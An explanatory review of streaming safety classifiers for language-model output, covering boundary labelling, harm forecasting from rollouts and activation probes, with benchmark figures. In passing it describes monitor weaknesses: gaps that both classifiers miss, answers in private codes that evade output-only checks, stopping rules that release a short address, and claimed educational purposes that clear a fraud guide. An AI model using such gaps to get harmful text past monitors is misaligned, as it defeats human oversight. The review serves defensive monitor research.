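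### Keeping an output-only classifier as a second check

An output-only classifier works best on text that is harmful whatever the user asked, such as complete instructions for making a nerve agent. A fictional frame or a claim to be a researcher doesn't make these instructions less dangerous, but it might lead a classifier that reads the request to allow them. An output-only classifier receives that framing only if the model repeats it in the answer.

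An output-only classifier may also cope better with unfamiliar attacks. Sharma and colleagues tested their classifiers on kinds of jailbreak left out of the training data, and the output-only classifiers did better on these than on the familiar kinds. The researchers suggest that the requests were worded in new ways, while the answers could still resemble the training data. Some of the new jailbreaks also seemed to make the model write worse answers, which may have looked more suspicious.

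Results on the Southeast Asian benchmark are less encouraging. When a harmful response followed a safe request, Llama Guard misjudged more than 99% of the pairs, often labelling both the request and the response safe. Hiding the request hardly changed its verdicts on responses to safe requests, so an output-only check with the same classifier would have missed most of these harmful responses too. But many of the pairs may be borderline, because the benchmark labels disputed cases "sensitive", and Tasawong and colleagues counted sensitive requests as safe but sensitive responses as harmful.

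A second check is useful only if it catches cases that the first one misses. Suppose an exchange classifier misses 10% of harmful responses and an output-only classifier misses 40%. If their errors are independent, both miss only 4%, but if the output-only classifier misses everything that the exchange classifier misses, both miss 10%. For two classifiers trained on the same synthetic data, the share that both miss is probably between these figures. Attackers will also look for the cases that both miss. The output-only classifier adds almost nothing against an answer disguised in a private code, so the exchange classifier must catch it alone.

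Adding the second classifier would take little computation, because the response makes up only about 3% of the text in an exchange at the average lengths in Sharma and colleagues' sample. False alarms are a greater concern. If each classifier wrongly stops 0.1% of harmless exchanges, together they can stop up to 0.2%. To keep the total at 0.1%, an operator has to make at least one of them less sensitive, which could lose more detections than the second check adds.

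Anthropic's researchers suggested keeping an output-only classifier alongside the exchange classifier as an additional defence, but they chose the simpler design and did not test the combination. The company has since added other layers. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which Claude assesses the whole conversation after responding.

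## Finding the point where a response turns harmful

Suppose a user asks for a stranger's home address and the model answers, "I found two people with that name. The one you mean lives at 14 Mill Lane." In most training data, this response would have a single label, harmful, which doesn't show that only the second sentence is harmful. A classifier trained on such data has only judged finished responses, but a streaming classifier has to judge partial ones, such as "I found two people with".

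Copying the final label to every token would mark the harmless opening as harmful. Training on complete responses and then judging prefixes also works poorly, as *From Judgment to Interference* shows. The researchers fine-tuned four classifiers on complete responses, then ran them on growing prefixes and stopped a response once a classifier had judged enough prefixes harmful. The largest, with 7 billion parameters, had a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless responses) of 0.93 on complete responses and 0.79 on prefixes. It caught 98% of harmful responses from their prefixes, but it wrongly stopped 37% of harmless ones, up from 7% on complete responses. The other three classifiers' macro-F1 fell by 3 to 10 points.

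Boundary detection means predicting whether the prefix has already become harmful. If the harm begins at token o, the training label is 0 for every token before o and 1 from o onwards. A boundary detector should let "I found two people with that name" pass and react somewhere in the second sentence. To train one, developers need to know where the harm begins in tens of thousands of responses, and few data sets record this.

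### Labelling harmful words

*From Judgment to Interference* proposes the Streaming Content Monitor, which learns from FineHarm, a data set of 29,082 request-response pairs. The researchers took responses from an existing safety data set and added more from a model without safety training. Three moderation tools labelled the added responses by majority vote. A language model then split every response into sentences and labelled each one. The researchers kept a response labelled harmful only if it had at least one harmful sentence, and a response labelled harmless only if it had none. In each harmful sentence, they labelled content words such as nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful and the remaining words as harmless. For example, in "lives at 14 Mill Lane", "lives" and "Lane" would be labelled harmful and "at" harmless.

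This rule is crude, but it worked better than two alternatives that were more elaborate. In the first, the researchers marked tokens to which a model without safety training gave a much higher probability than its safety-trained counterpart did. In the second, they asked GPT-4o-mini to delete words until the response became harmless, and marked the deleted words. Monitors trained on these labels reached macro-F1 scores of 0.90 and 0.93 respectively, against 0.98 with the content-word rule. That rule marks about 46% of the sentences and 33% of the words in harmful responses as harmful, so giving every sentence the response's label would have mislabelled more than half of them.

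The monitor has two scorers during training. One scores every token, and the other scores the whole response after the last token. The training minimises a combined loss:

L = α × L_token + (1 − α) × L_response + β × L_logic

The first two terms penalise wrong scores for tokens and for responses, and α and β set the balance. The third penalises a contradiction between the scorers. With r for the predicted probability that the response is harmful and m for the highest token score, it is

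L_logic = −log(1 − r + r × m)

If the response scorer gives a 90% probability of harm but the highest token score is 0.2, this loss is 1.27. If the highest token score rises to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.09. The researchers hoped that this link would teach the token scorer something about how responses continue. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the link raised the share of harmful responses caught from 92% to 97% and the false alarm rate from 0.7% to 2.3%.

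Only the token scorer runs in deployment. It stops the response once k tokens have scored above a threshold. As k increases from 1 to 10, precision rises from about 0.84 to 0.98 and recall falls from about 0.99 to 0.91. The researchers chose k = 4.

The four tokens need not be adjacent, and the count never resets, so longer responses are more likely to trigger false alarms. Suppose the monitor wrongly flags one harmless token in 1,000 and these errors are independent. It would stop fewer than 0.1% of harmless 400-token responses, but about 57% of harmless 4,000-token ones.

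The three versions of the monitor reached macro-F1 scores of 0.96 to 0.98. They stopped harmful responses after 18% of the text, on average. Harmful responses in FineHarm average about 415 words, so a user reading along would have seen roughly 75 words.

But FineHarm is probably easier than real traffic. The researchers started with about 43,600 responses and kept 29,082. More than 13,000 of the dropped responses were harmless. The only filter they describe drops responses whose sentence labels conflict with the response label. The test set comes from what remained, so it lacks many of the borderline cases most likely to cause false alarms.

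In FineHarm, the request alone is also often enough to predict whether the response is harmful. Nearly 99% of the harmful responses answer harmful requests, while most harmless responses answer harmless ones. A monitor that classified responses only by whether the request was harmful would have a macro-F1 of 0.78. The Streaming Content Monitor does much better, so it must be using the response, but some of its early stops may depend more on the request than on anything the model had written.

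### Locating the first harmful token

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes two classifiers from Alibaba's Qwen team. Qwen3Guard-Gen judges complete text, and Qwen3Guard-Stream judges a response token by token. To train Qwen3Guard-Stream, the team used Qwen3Guard-Gen to find the point where each response already labelled as harmful became harmful.

The researchers cut each response after every token and had several language models continue each prefix, producing sampled continuations called rollouts. Qwen3Guard-Gen then judged the completed responses. If it judged at least 85% of a prefix's completions harmful, the end of that prefix became a candidate for the point where the response turns harmful. The researchers chose 85% because that threshold agreed well with human annotations in a pilot.

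Rollouts alone would put the boundary too early. If a model would give out a stranger's address, nearly every continuation of "I found two people" may end with the address, although those words don't reveal it. So a second, larger model read each candidate prefix, with instructions to judge only that text and not what might follow. The boundary is the first token at which both the rollouts and the larger model indicate harm. That token and all later ones receive the response's label, and the earlier tokens count as safe.

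This method doesn't need a human to mark tokens, but it takes a lot of computation. With ten rollouts per prefix, a 400-token response would require 4,000 continuations and 4,000 verdicts.

Qwen3Guard-Stream is a Qwen3 language model with small added layers, called classification heads, that turn its internal state into probabilities. One set of heads classifies the request once it is complete. The other classifies the response after each token, giving a severity level and a category such as violence or self-harm. Like Anthropic's exchange classifier, Qwen3Guard-Stream reuses its computations from earlier text.

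There are three severity levels: safe, controversial and unsafe. Controversial content is content that some operators would allow and others would block. Few examples had this label, so the team added it to more. They split the training data in half and trained a strict model and a lenient one on each half by varying the ratio of safe to unsafe examples. Each pair of models then labelled the other half, and the team marked an example as controversial if the two models disagreed. An operator can treat this class as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode).

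A response counts as harmful only if two consecutive tokens are labeled unsafe or controversial, so a single stray label can't end a response. With this rule, the streaming models averaged about two to three F1 points lower across seven English benchmarks than the versions that read the complete response.

The team compared Qwen3Guard-Stream's flags with human judgements of where harm begins. Annotators often disagreed about the exact token, so the team asked them to mark the first harmful sentence instead and discarded responses on which they still disagreed. In about 86% of the 813 remaining responses, the classifier's first flagged token was inside the marked sentence. On 569 responses that also included the model's reasoning, the classifier detected the harm within 128 tokens in about 67% of cases.

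Kavumba and colleagues, who reused the 813 responses to test their own forecasting model, report that the marked sentence is the first one in 91% of them. A classifier that flagged the opening words of every response would therefore have beaten Qwen3Guard-Stream's 86% on this measure. The test also could not have penalized it for flagging harmless responses, because all 813 are harmful. The test shows that Qwen3Guard-Stream reacts quickly to responses that are harmful from the start, but it provides little evidence of whether the classifier can hold off flagging during a long harmless opening.

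### Judging whole sentences

*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that single tokens carry too little meaning for reliable verdicts. Its classifier, also called SentGuard, checks the response at the end of each sentence. The system holds each sentence back until the check is complete, but the model writes the next one in the meantime, so the user notices little delay.

SentGuard is a fine-tuned language model with 4 billion parameters that writes "safe", "uncertain" or "unsafe" as its verdict. "Uncertain" is for prefixes that contain warning signs but no clear harm yet. Yu and colleagues treated an "uncertain" verdict as a reason to stop in their streaming tests.

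The researchers trained SentGuard on StreamSafe, a data set of about 8,900 full conversations and 52,600 partial ones. For each harmful response, they identified the first sentence with evidence of harm. They labelled up to two prefixes ending before that point "safe", and up to three ending just after it, along with the full response, "unsafe". From each safe response, they took one early prefix and the full text, and labelled both "safe". The training data therefore contains many pairs of prefixes that differ by only a sentence or two but have opposite labels.

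To measure how much the prefixes helped, the researchers also trained a version of SentGuard on full responses alone. On WildGuardTest, a public benchmark, the version trained with prefixes caught 89% of harmful responses within two sentences, compared with 61% for the version without them. Some of this gain could come from a lower threshold for flagging any response, harmful or not. Yu and colleagues say a lower threshold does not fully explain the gain, because the advantage persists at later sentences. But a lower threshold would also raise detection at later sentences, and they give no false positive rates for this comparison.

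Yu and colleagues' main comparison does include false positives. Their table shows the share of harmful responses that each classifier caught within two sentences, and the share of harmless responses that it flagged at any point. They report that SentGuard, on average, caught 90.5% of the harmful responses and flagged 7.41% of the harmless ones.

| Benchmark | Caught, SentGuard | Caught, Qwen3Guard-Stream 8B | Wrongly flagged, SentGuard | Wrongly flagged, Qwen3Guard-Stream 8B |
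|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 83.5% | 76.6% | 7.9% | 10.8% |
| Safe-RLHF | 98.3% | 92.0% | 15.2% | 15.3% |
| XSTest | 92.3% | 89.7% | 4.6% | 3.8% |
| WildGuardTest | 88.7% | 52.8% | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| StreamSafe | 89.8% | 36.9% | 4.8% | 12.6% |

SentGuard has an advantage on StreamSafe because it was trained on data from the same source. On the other four benchmarks, SentGuard caught an average of 91% of harmful responses within two sentences, compared with 78% for Qwen3Guard-Stream. Both had false positive rates of about 8%. Most of SentGuard's lead comes from WildGuardTest.

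However, the measure counts sentences from the start of the response rather than from where the harm begins. If a response turns harmful in its sixth sentence, a classifier that flags the first sentence gets full credit for early detection, even though it reacted to text that wasn't harmful. High scores are therefore evidence that a classifier flags responses early, but not necessarily that it finds the point where they turn harmful.

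The "sentences" are also shorter than ordinary sentences. The software that splits the text cuts at every comma, full stop, question mark and exclamation mark, including the full stops inside abbreviations, decimal numbers and web addresses. "Add 2.5 ml, then stir." becomes three pieces: "Add 2.", "5 ml," and "then stir." In the responses that Yu and colleagues used to measure delay, a piece averaged about 10 tokens, so catching harm "within two sentences" means catching it within about 20 tokens.

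### Tokens, sentences and fixed intervals

The warning "Mix bleach with ammonia and you will make a toxic gas" reads like an instruction after its first four words. A classifier that checks every token has to classify the text at that point, while one that waits for the full stop classifies the whole warning. If the writer puts a comma after "ammonia", though, SentGuard's splitter sends the classifier only those four words.

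A monitor that checks at fixed intervals, say every 32 tokens, might check right after "ammonia" or only after two more sentences have made the meaning plain. Fixed intervals are easy to implement and work for code and tables, where punctuation is a poor guide to meaning. But a check may come mid-thought, and harmful text can continue for up to 31 tokens before the next one.

At the end of each sentence, a classifier that scores every token has the same context as one that checks only there, since both have processed the whole prefix. But classifiers make mistakes on unfinished phrases, and one that checks every token of a 160-token response has 160 chances to make a mistake, compared with 16 if it checks every 10 tokens. Requiring two consecutive flags, or four in total, gives some of the stability of sentence checks without waiting for the end of a sentence.

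These rules let slightly more harmful text through. In the address example, "14 Mill Lane" may be only three or four tokens long, so a monitor that waits for four harmful tokens could release the whole address even if it correctly flagged the first token. A monitor that holds back each sentence until it has been checked would release none of it.

The computation required also depends on whether the classifier reprocesses earlier tokens at each check. Zhao and colleagues simulated running Qwen3Guard-Gen every 32 tokens, which meant reprocessing the whole response so far each time. For a response of 1,024 tokens, that adds up to 16,896 tokens, compared with 1,024 for a classifier that processes each token once, and the gap widens as responses grow longer.

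None of these experiments isolates the effect of the interval between checks. SentGuard and Qwen3Guard-Stream differ in training data, size and output format as well as in how often they check. A fairer test would be to train one classifier on one set of prefixes and vary only the interval between its verdicts.

### How arbitrary the boundary is

In "The one you mean lives at 14 Mill Lane", the harm could begin at "The one you mean", where the model commits to answering; at "14", where it starts to reveal the address; or at "Lane", where the address becomes usable. Each choice is defensible. Kavumba and colleagues note that a harmful sentence typically opens with neutral words, so even correctly labeling the sentence as harmful doesn't define the exact token where the harm begins.

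Labelling methods differ on where a response turns harmful. FineHarm marks scattered content words as harmful and labels a harmless sentence as harmless even when it follows a harmful one, whereas Qwen3Guard's labels stay harmful once the boundary is crossed. Qwen3Guard's boundary also depends on which models write the rollouts, which model judges the prefix and where the team sets the threshold. Lowering the threshold from 85% to 70% would move some boundaries earlier. A classifier trained on such labels learns the effects of these choices along with whatever real shift toward harm the text contains.

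The boundary also depends on what an operator counts as harmful. A strict operator might want to stop a response at its first controversial sentence, while a lenient one would let that sentence pass. A single boundary per response cannot suit both, but Qwen3Guard's middle class, between safe and unsafe, lets operators choose between two boundaries.

Boundary labels can also be tied to one tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. Suppose a data set records that a response turns harmful at token 37. Another model may split the same text differently, so its 37th token falls a few words earlier or later. To train that model, developers have to convert every label. Kavumba and colleagues include this and the cost of labelling among their reasons to forecast harm instead of marking a boundary. *NExT-Guard* (2026) proposes a streaming monitor that needs no token-level labels.

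The tokenizer problem is the easiest to solve, because developers can record the point where a response turns harmful as a character position instead of a token position. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) describe doing this for a streaming classifier in *HaloGuard 2.0*, a technical report from Astroware. They convert the position to tokens only when training starts, and they count a token that straddles the boundary as harmful.

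### When a classifier judges the request instead

Lenin and colleagues first trained their classifier on 478,532 responses, of which 144,721 were harmful. Only 2.2% of the harmful ones had any safe text before the harm, because models without safety training tend to start complying immediately. So the classifier had to learn to flag harm at the first token, when almost all the evidence is in the request.

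The researchers tested the classifier on matched pairs, each with one request, a safe response and a harmful response. It labelled both responses correctly in only 13.9% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. A classifier can score below chance if it relies on the request, because it then gives both responses the same label and gets one wrong.

To correct this, they generated another 106,043 responses, pairing each safe response with a harmful one to the same request. About half of the harmful responses began with safe text, such as a caveat or a refusal. The researchers generated the safe opening and the harmful continuation separately, so they knew exactly where the boundary was without needing rollouts to find it. During training, mistakes within 16 tokens of the boundary counted three times as much as others.

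Two failed attempts show why the pairing matters. When the researchers relabelled 19,033 borderline responses as safe without adding harmful counterparts, false positives halved, but recall fell by 17 points because the classifier began to treat whole topics as safe. In the other attempt, one model wrote the safe half of each pair and another wrote the harmful half. Accuracy on matched pairs rose to 88%, but average F1 on public benchmarks improved by only 0.16 points, probably because the classifier had learned to tell the two models' writing styles apart.

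The released classifier averages the weights of the original model and a version fine-tuned on the new pairs. Its average F1 on six benchmarks is 83.6, up from 72.8, and it raises 912 false alarms instead of 1,465. The classifier stops a response if one token scores at least 0.975 or two in a row score at least 0.70. The single-token condition lets it react to very short harmful answers, which a rule that waits for four flagged tokens might miss.

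The improvement may be smaller on new data, because Lenin and colleagues designed the extra training data partly around the first model's errors on the same six benchmarks. They did exclude the benchmark responses themselves. On WildGuardTest, the released classifier still misses 30% of harmful responses.

A response made by joining a safe opening to a harmful continuation has an exact boundary, but boundaries in natural responses may be less clear. When a model drifts from general chemistry into a usable recipe over several paragraphs, there may be no single point where the response turns harmful, and annotators could reasonably put the boundary in different places.

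## Forecasting where a response is heading

Forecasting means predicting from the prefix how harmful the finished response is likely to be. It does not require finding the point where the harm begins. Suppose the model from the address example has written "I found two people with that name. The one you mean lives at". A boundary detector should label this prefix harmless because no address has appeared yet. If 95 of 100 continuations would supply the address, a forecaster should score the prefix 0.95, and it can stop the response before the street name.

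Unlike Qwen3Guard's boundary labels, a forecast can go back down. For example, if the model continues with "an address I can't share", most of the risk is gone.

*AERIC* (2026) describes a monitor trained to predict whether harm will begin within the next H tokens. If the harm begins at token o, the label at token t is 1 when 0 ≤ o − t ≤ H. Someone must still locate o to assign these labels. Kavumba and colleagues avoid this step by predicting only how the finished response will turn out.

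### How StreamGuard learns to forecast

StreamGuard, the classifier that Kavumba and colleagues built, learns to predict the average harm of the responses that could follow from a prefix:

V(x, first t tokens) = E[ O(x, first t tokens + continuation) ]

Here x is the request, O is a judge that scores a finished response from 0 to 1, and the average is over continuations drawn from a distribution q. If q matched the guarded model's distribution and the judge made no mistakes, V would equal the ideal monitor's p_t.

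Nobody can score every possible continuation, so the researchers sample some rollouts and average the judge's scores. If four rollouts score 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.2, the target is 0.5. The target stays at 0.5 even if the response in the training data ended harmfully. Anthropic's first output-only classifier was trained on the verdict for that one response, which amounts to using a single rollout.

For StreamGuard, the researchers drew 16 rollouts per prefix, four each from two Llama 3 models and two Qwen2.5 models. The distribution q is therefore a mixture of generators:

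q = α_1 × π_1 + α_2 × π_2 + α_3 × π_3 + α_4 × π_4

where π_j is the distribution of continuations from model j and the weights α_j, here all 1/4, add up to 1. With 16 independent rollouts, the standard error of a target is at most 0.125, compared with 0.25 for four.

StreamGuard itself is a Llama 3 model with an added layer that produces a score s after each token. For a prefix with target v, the training minimises the cross-entropy loss

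L = −v × log(s) − (1 − v) × log(1 − s)

The loss is always lowest when s equals v. If v is 0.5, for example, the loss is 0.69 at s = 0.5 and 1.20 at s = 0.9. Because the loss is linear in v, random errors in the targets tend to cancel over many similar prefixes. After the last token there is nothing left to forecast, so the target is the data set's label for the response, 0 or 1. In use, StreamGuard stops a response when two consecutive tokens score above 0.5.

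Sampling 16 rollouts after every token of a 400-token response would take 6,400 continuations. Labelling only about every eighth token reduces this to roughly 800, and a version of StreamGuard trained this way performed almost as well. The researchers sampled rollouts only for harmful requests, because all the harmful responses in their training data answered such requests. StreamGuard was therefore trained on no examples of a harmless request leading to a harmful response, so it may be poor at forecasting harm the user did not ask for.

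The targets are attached to pieces of text rather than token positions, so developers can reuse them for models with other tokenizers. A 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model trained on targets built for Llama averaged an F1 of 81.3 on responses, compared with 80.2 for the Llama version of the same size.

### Results against boundary detection

Kavumba and colleagues compared StreamGuard with the boundary detector Qwen3Guard-Stream. They measured timing on the Qwen team's 813 harmful responses and counted a stop as on time if it came before the end of the first harmful sentence. They measured false positives on XSTest-Resp, which includes harmless responses worded much like harmful requests. The table gives Qwen3Guard-Stream's results in strict mode.

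| | StreamGuard 8B | Qwen3Guard-Stream 8B | StreamGuard 3B | Qwen3Guard-Stream 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped on time | 92.6% | 89.9% | 92.4% | 91.0% |
| Stopped late | 2.5% | 2.2% | 2.8% | 2.7% |
| Missed | 4.9% | 7.9% | 4.8% | 6.3% |
| False positives on XSTest-Resp | 4.5% | 4.6% | 6.0% | 4.9% |
| Average F1 on six response benchmarks | 81.9 | 80.4 | 81.0 | 81.0 |

At 8 billion parameters, StreamGuard missed about 24 fewer of the 813 responses than Qwen3Guard-Stream, with almost the same false positive rate. At the smaller size, it also missed fewer but had more false positives. Qwen3Guard-Stream's 4B version did better than its 8B version on timing and average F1, so the 8B comparison somewhat overstates forecasting's advantage over the best boundary detector.

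The timing test also favours forecasting, because a stop at the first word counts as on time. More than half of StreamGuard's lead in average F1 at 8B comes from one benchmark, SafeRLHF, where it is 4.6 points ahead. On HarmBench it is 1.7 points behind.

These results also cannot isolate the benefit of forecasting, because the two classifiers have different base models and training data. Both did learn partly from verdicts by Qwen3Guard-Gen, the version that judges complete text. A cleaner experiment would train the same base model twice on the same prefixes, once with boundary labels and once with forecasts.

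Qwen3Guard-Gen averages 83.6 on the six benchmarks at 8B, 3.2 points above Qwen3Guard-Stream and 1.7 above StreamGuard. Judging before the response ends probably explains part of this gap, but the classifiers differ in other ways. Qwen3Guard-Gen writes its verdict as text, while the streaming classifiers use added layers to score each token. The streaming classifiers also cannot take back a false alarm, whereas Qwen3Guard-Gen gives one verdict after reading everything. Reading the finished response doesn't guarantee a better result. WildGuard, an older 7-billion-parameter classifier, also reads the finished response but averages 81.4, slightly below StreamGuard.

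To estimate how much accuracy is lost by judging early, researchers could compare StreamGuard's score after the last token with its verdict from the whole stream. The model, training data and output format would be the same in both cases.

### Using a forecast to avoid needless stops

StreamGuard forecasts harm to stop responses sooner. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses forecasts to let through responses that a streaming classifier would have stopped needlessly. The paper's example is a response about preventing overdoses that a classifier blocks at the word "overdose".

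FreoStream uses a fine-tuned version of Qwen3Guard-Stream with 0.6 billion parameters to score every token. When the model flags one, a second copy with some extra trained weights summarises what is likely to come next, reasons about whether the response is harmful, and gives its own verdict. The system stops the response only if both copies judge it harmful. The response continues while the second copy reasons, which limits the delay but can let more harmful text through.

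To train the second copy, Wang and colleagues collected 6,240 responses that a larger streaming classifier had flagged, rightly or wrongly. GPT-4o read only the text before the flag and summarised the likely continuation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared each summary with the real continuation, and the researchers dropped poor matches. GPT-4o was then given the correct verdict and wrote the reasoning.

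The researchers tested FreoStream on jailbreaks and on harmless requests about sensitive subjects. With GPT-4o as the guarded model, the original Qwen3Guard-Stream 0.6B let 17.2% of the jailbreaks succeed and caused 28.4% of the harmless requests to be refused. FreoStream reduced these figures to 12.5% and 7.2%. Without the second copy's reasoning, the figures were 12.0% and 28.7%, so the reasoning prevented three-quarters of the wrongful refusals and let through only slightly more attacks. With DeepSeek-R1 as the guarded model, the reasoning reduced wrongful refusals from 20.9% to 9.4% and hardly changed how many attacks succeeded.

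FreoStream's better defence against jailbreaks comes from fine-tuning the first copy. Wang and colleagues say that this step extracts the safety-relevant part of what the model learns from the reasoning examples. Let g be the gradient from the token labels, the direction in which training adjusts the model's weights. The researchers project the gradient from the reasoning examples onto g, which gives c × g for some number c, and add the result to g, so the update is (1 + c) × g. The reasoning examples therefore only rescale the update from the token labels, and most of the improvement probably comes from those labels.

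Two of the four kinds of jailbreak in the tests were also in the training data, which may exaggerate the improvement. But the success rate of WordGame, an attack that was not in the training data, also fell, from 36.3% to 27.4%.

The predicted continuation gives the second copy no new evidence, because the model derives it from the same prefix. An ideal classifier would already have taken the likely continuations into account, so the benefit must come from the additional training and computation. Because the experiment removed the entire second check, it cannot show whether predicting the continuation helps more than reasoning about the prefix again.

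A second check can also clear answers too readily. In one example, a user asks for a step-by-step guide to a hypothetical fraud for educational purposes. The first copy flags the answer, and the second overrules it because of that purpose. Wang and colleagues count this as a corrected error, but attackers often claim such purposes too. The small change in attack success suggests that overruling the first copy rarely helped attackers in these tests.

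*AERIC* provides further evidence that a forecaster should look for signs of safety as well as danger. On a set of harmful and harmless personal advice, a score for approaching harm had an AUROC of 0.687, meaning that a random harmful response scored above a random harmless one 68.7% of the time. Adding a second score for signs of a safe or supportive continuation raised this to 0.843. On a set of conversations, the same change raised the AUROC only from 0.684 to 0.699. Both tests used the smoothed score at the end of each response, so they are weak evidence of how accurate the early forecasts were.

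### Stopping text for what it might have become

A forecaster can stop a response that would have stayed harmless to the end. If StreamGuard's scores were exact, half of the responses it stopped at a score of 0.5 would have ended harmlessly. These mistakes are also hard to contest, because a forecaster's correct and incorrect stops may both leave only harmless text. When a boundary detector stops a response, a reviewer can check whether the text is harmful.

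The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* says that rollouts "may overestimate the risk of certain tokens", so the Qwen team had a second model check its boundary labels. For forecasting, however, the high risk is real, and the operator has to decide whether it justifies stopping a response that is harmless so far.

How much a forecaster overreacts depends partly on how developers combine the rollout scores. Kavumba and colleagues compared the mean, highest and lowest scores as training targets for StreamGuard, which would be 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1 in the example above, and the mean was the best compromise. With the highest score as the target, StreamGuard learns to stop text that might become harmful, even if most continuations are harmless. It stopped 95.1% of the harmful responses on time, but false positives on XSTest-Resp rose from 4.5% with the mean to 6.8%, and average F1 fell from 81.9 to 79.0.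 With the lowest score, false positives fell to 4.1%, but StreamGuard stopped only 82.5% of the harmful responses on time.

The researchers respond to the worry about overreaction by pointing to StreamGuard's false positive rate, which at 8B is no higher than Qwen3Guard-Stream's. This shows that StreamGuard does not stop responses indiscriminately. But XSTest-Resp mainly tests whether a classifier overreacts to alarming words, while the worry is about responses that seem to be heading for harm and then turn back, such as one that begins to comply and ends by refusing. A more direct test would let the guarded model finish many prefixes that StreamGuard scored at around 0.7, then check whether about 70% of the completed responses were harmful.

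### The choice of generators and judge

A forecast also depends on which models wrote the rollouts. Suppose that in the earlier example, one model wrote the rollouts that scored 0.9 and 0.8, and another wrote those that scored 0.1 and 0.2. The risk is then 0.85 for the first model and 0.15 for the second, so the target of 0.5 is wrong for both.

Kavumba and colleagues trained StreamGuard 8B on rollouts from different sources:

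| Source of rollouts | Stopped on time | Missed | False positives on XSTest-Resp | Average F1 on responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 93.8% | 4.6% | 5.2% | 80.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.9% | 7.8% | 4.4% | 80.4 |
| Two models | 90.3% | 6.5% | 4.3% | 81.1 |
| Four models | 92.6% | 4.9% | 4.5% | 81.9 |

Using Llama or Qwen to generate the rollouts changed the share of harmful responses stopped on time by about 8 percentage points, roughly three times StreamGuard's lead over Qwen3Guard-Stream 8B. With rollouts from Qwen2.5 7B alone, StreamGuard stopped fewer harmful responses on time than the boundary detector and had the same average F1. One possible reason is that Qwen's continuations returned to safe text more often, which would have lowered the targets.

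Kavumba and colleagues conclude that StreamGuard is robust to such choices overall, and its scores on requests hardly changed. For responses, they recommend a varied mixture of models to reduce dependence on the tendencies of any one. They advise against generators that make every opening look dangerous or refuse so often that the risk disappears. An operator who guards only one model could instead draw the rollouts from that model, which should bring the forecasts closer to its actual risk but might make them less accurate for other models.

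The researchers did not test how much the choice of judge matters. They used Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B in strict mode, which counts even controversial continuations as harmful. Averaging 16 verdicts reduces the effect of the judge's random mistakes, but not of its consistent ones. If the judge wrongly treats all discussion of drug doses as harmful, the target for a pharmacist's answer will be close to 1 however many rollouts the researchers sample. An operator with different rules could keep the rollouts, but would need to have another judge score them and then retrain the classifier.

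## Reading the model's internal activations as it writes

The classifiers described so far are separate models that must process the request and response themselves. But the guarded model has already processed the same text to write its next token. A probe is a small classifier that takes the internal activations from that processing as input, so it doesn't need a second language model.

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the token's activations, a list of several thousand numbers. The model computes the probabilities for the next token from the last layer's activations. To predict well, the model has to encode many features of the text so far in its activations, such as the subject, the language and whether the answer began as a refusal.

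The simplest kind is the linear probe, which *Telling FIBS* (2026), a paper that also tries probes on sabotage and deception, describes as the best studied. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ(W · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the list of activations, W the list of weights and b the constant. The sum inside the brackets is the logit. Suppose a token had only three activations, 0.5, −1.2 and 2.0, with weights 1, 0.5 and 1.5 and a constant of −2. The logit would be 0.5 − 0.6 + 3.0 − 2 = 0.9, which gives a score of 0.71. A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5. Training changes only W and b, so the guarded model behaves as it did before.

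A classifier as simple as a weighted sum can work because the guarded model has already done the difficult processing. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports that such sums separate harmful from harmless requests in 12 models, and that 100 labelled examples of each kind are enough to find the weights. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) used somewhat larger probes, with less than 0.2% as many parameters as the guarded model, on Llama 3.1 8B. These probes had F1 scores of 99% on one benchmark and 83% and 84% on two others.

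*Constitutional Classifiers++* estimates the cost of a probe that reads every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model. With 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, each token needs one multiplication and one addition per activation:

2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations

A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about two operations per parameter, or 8 billion per token, roughly 21,000 times as many as the probe. The guarded model itself needs about 54 billion, so the probe adds less than a thousandth of one percent, little enough that an operator can score every token. The score is also available as soon as the model has processed the token, while a separate classifier would still have to process it. Zhang and colleagues save computation in a similar way when Claude assesses its own conversation after responding.

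### How much of the model to reuse

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic compared several ways of reusing a model's computations. They trained detectors, which judged only requests, on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get help with biological weapons. They compared these detectors with separate classifiers of different sizes, mainly by how much each caught at false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%.

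A linear probe on the average of all the activations in the request did worse than even the smallest separate classifier, which used 0.6% as much computing as the guarded model. In a long request, a few dangerous sentences hardly change the average. A probe that scored each token, smoothed the scores with a moving average and took the highest value did better. It performed between separate classifiers that used 2% and 9% as much computing as the guarded model, while using only around 0.1% itself.

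They also retrained a copy of the model's last layer as a classifier, sharing the earlier layers with the guarded model. It performed about as well as a separate classifier that added 25% to the compute, while adding about 4% by an illustrative estimate. Retraining more layers brought no clear improvement, which suggests that most of the useful information was already present before the last layer.

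The harmful test prompts included 2,500 from people who had attacked other Claude models without knowing about these detectors. Cunningham and colleagues warn that probes might do worse against people attacking them directly, partly because probes are built into the model under attack.

### Training a probe to judge unfinished text

The probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* has to judge exchanges, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does, while the model is still writing. It uses the formula above, with h containing the activations from all layers. The training data has only one label for each exchange, so the researchers had to train a token-by-token score without knowing where the harm begins.

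They first smoothed the scores by averaging the logits of the last 16 tokens. Suppose a harmless answer mentions a toxin, and the toxin's token has a logit of 8 while the 15 tokens before it each have a logit of −2. On its own, the toxin's token would score 0.9997 and stop the response. The average logit is −1.4, which gives a score of 0.20, so the response continues.

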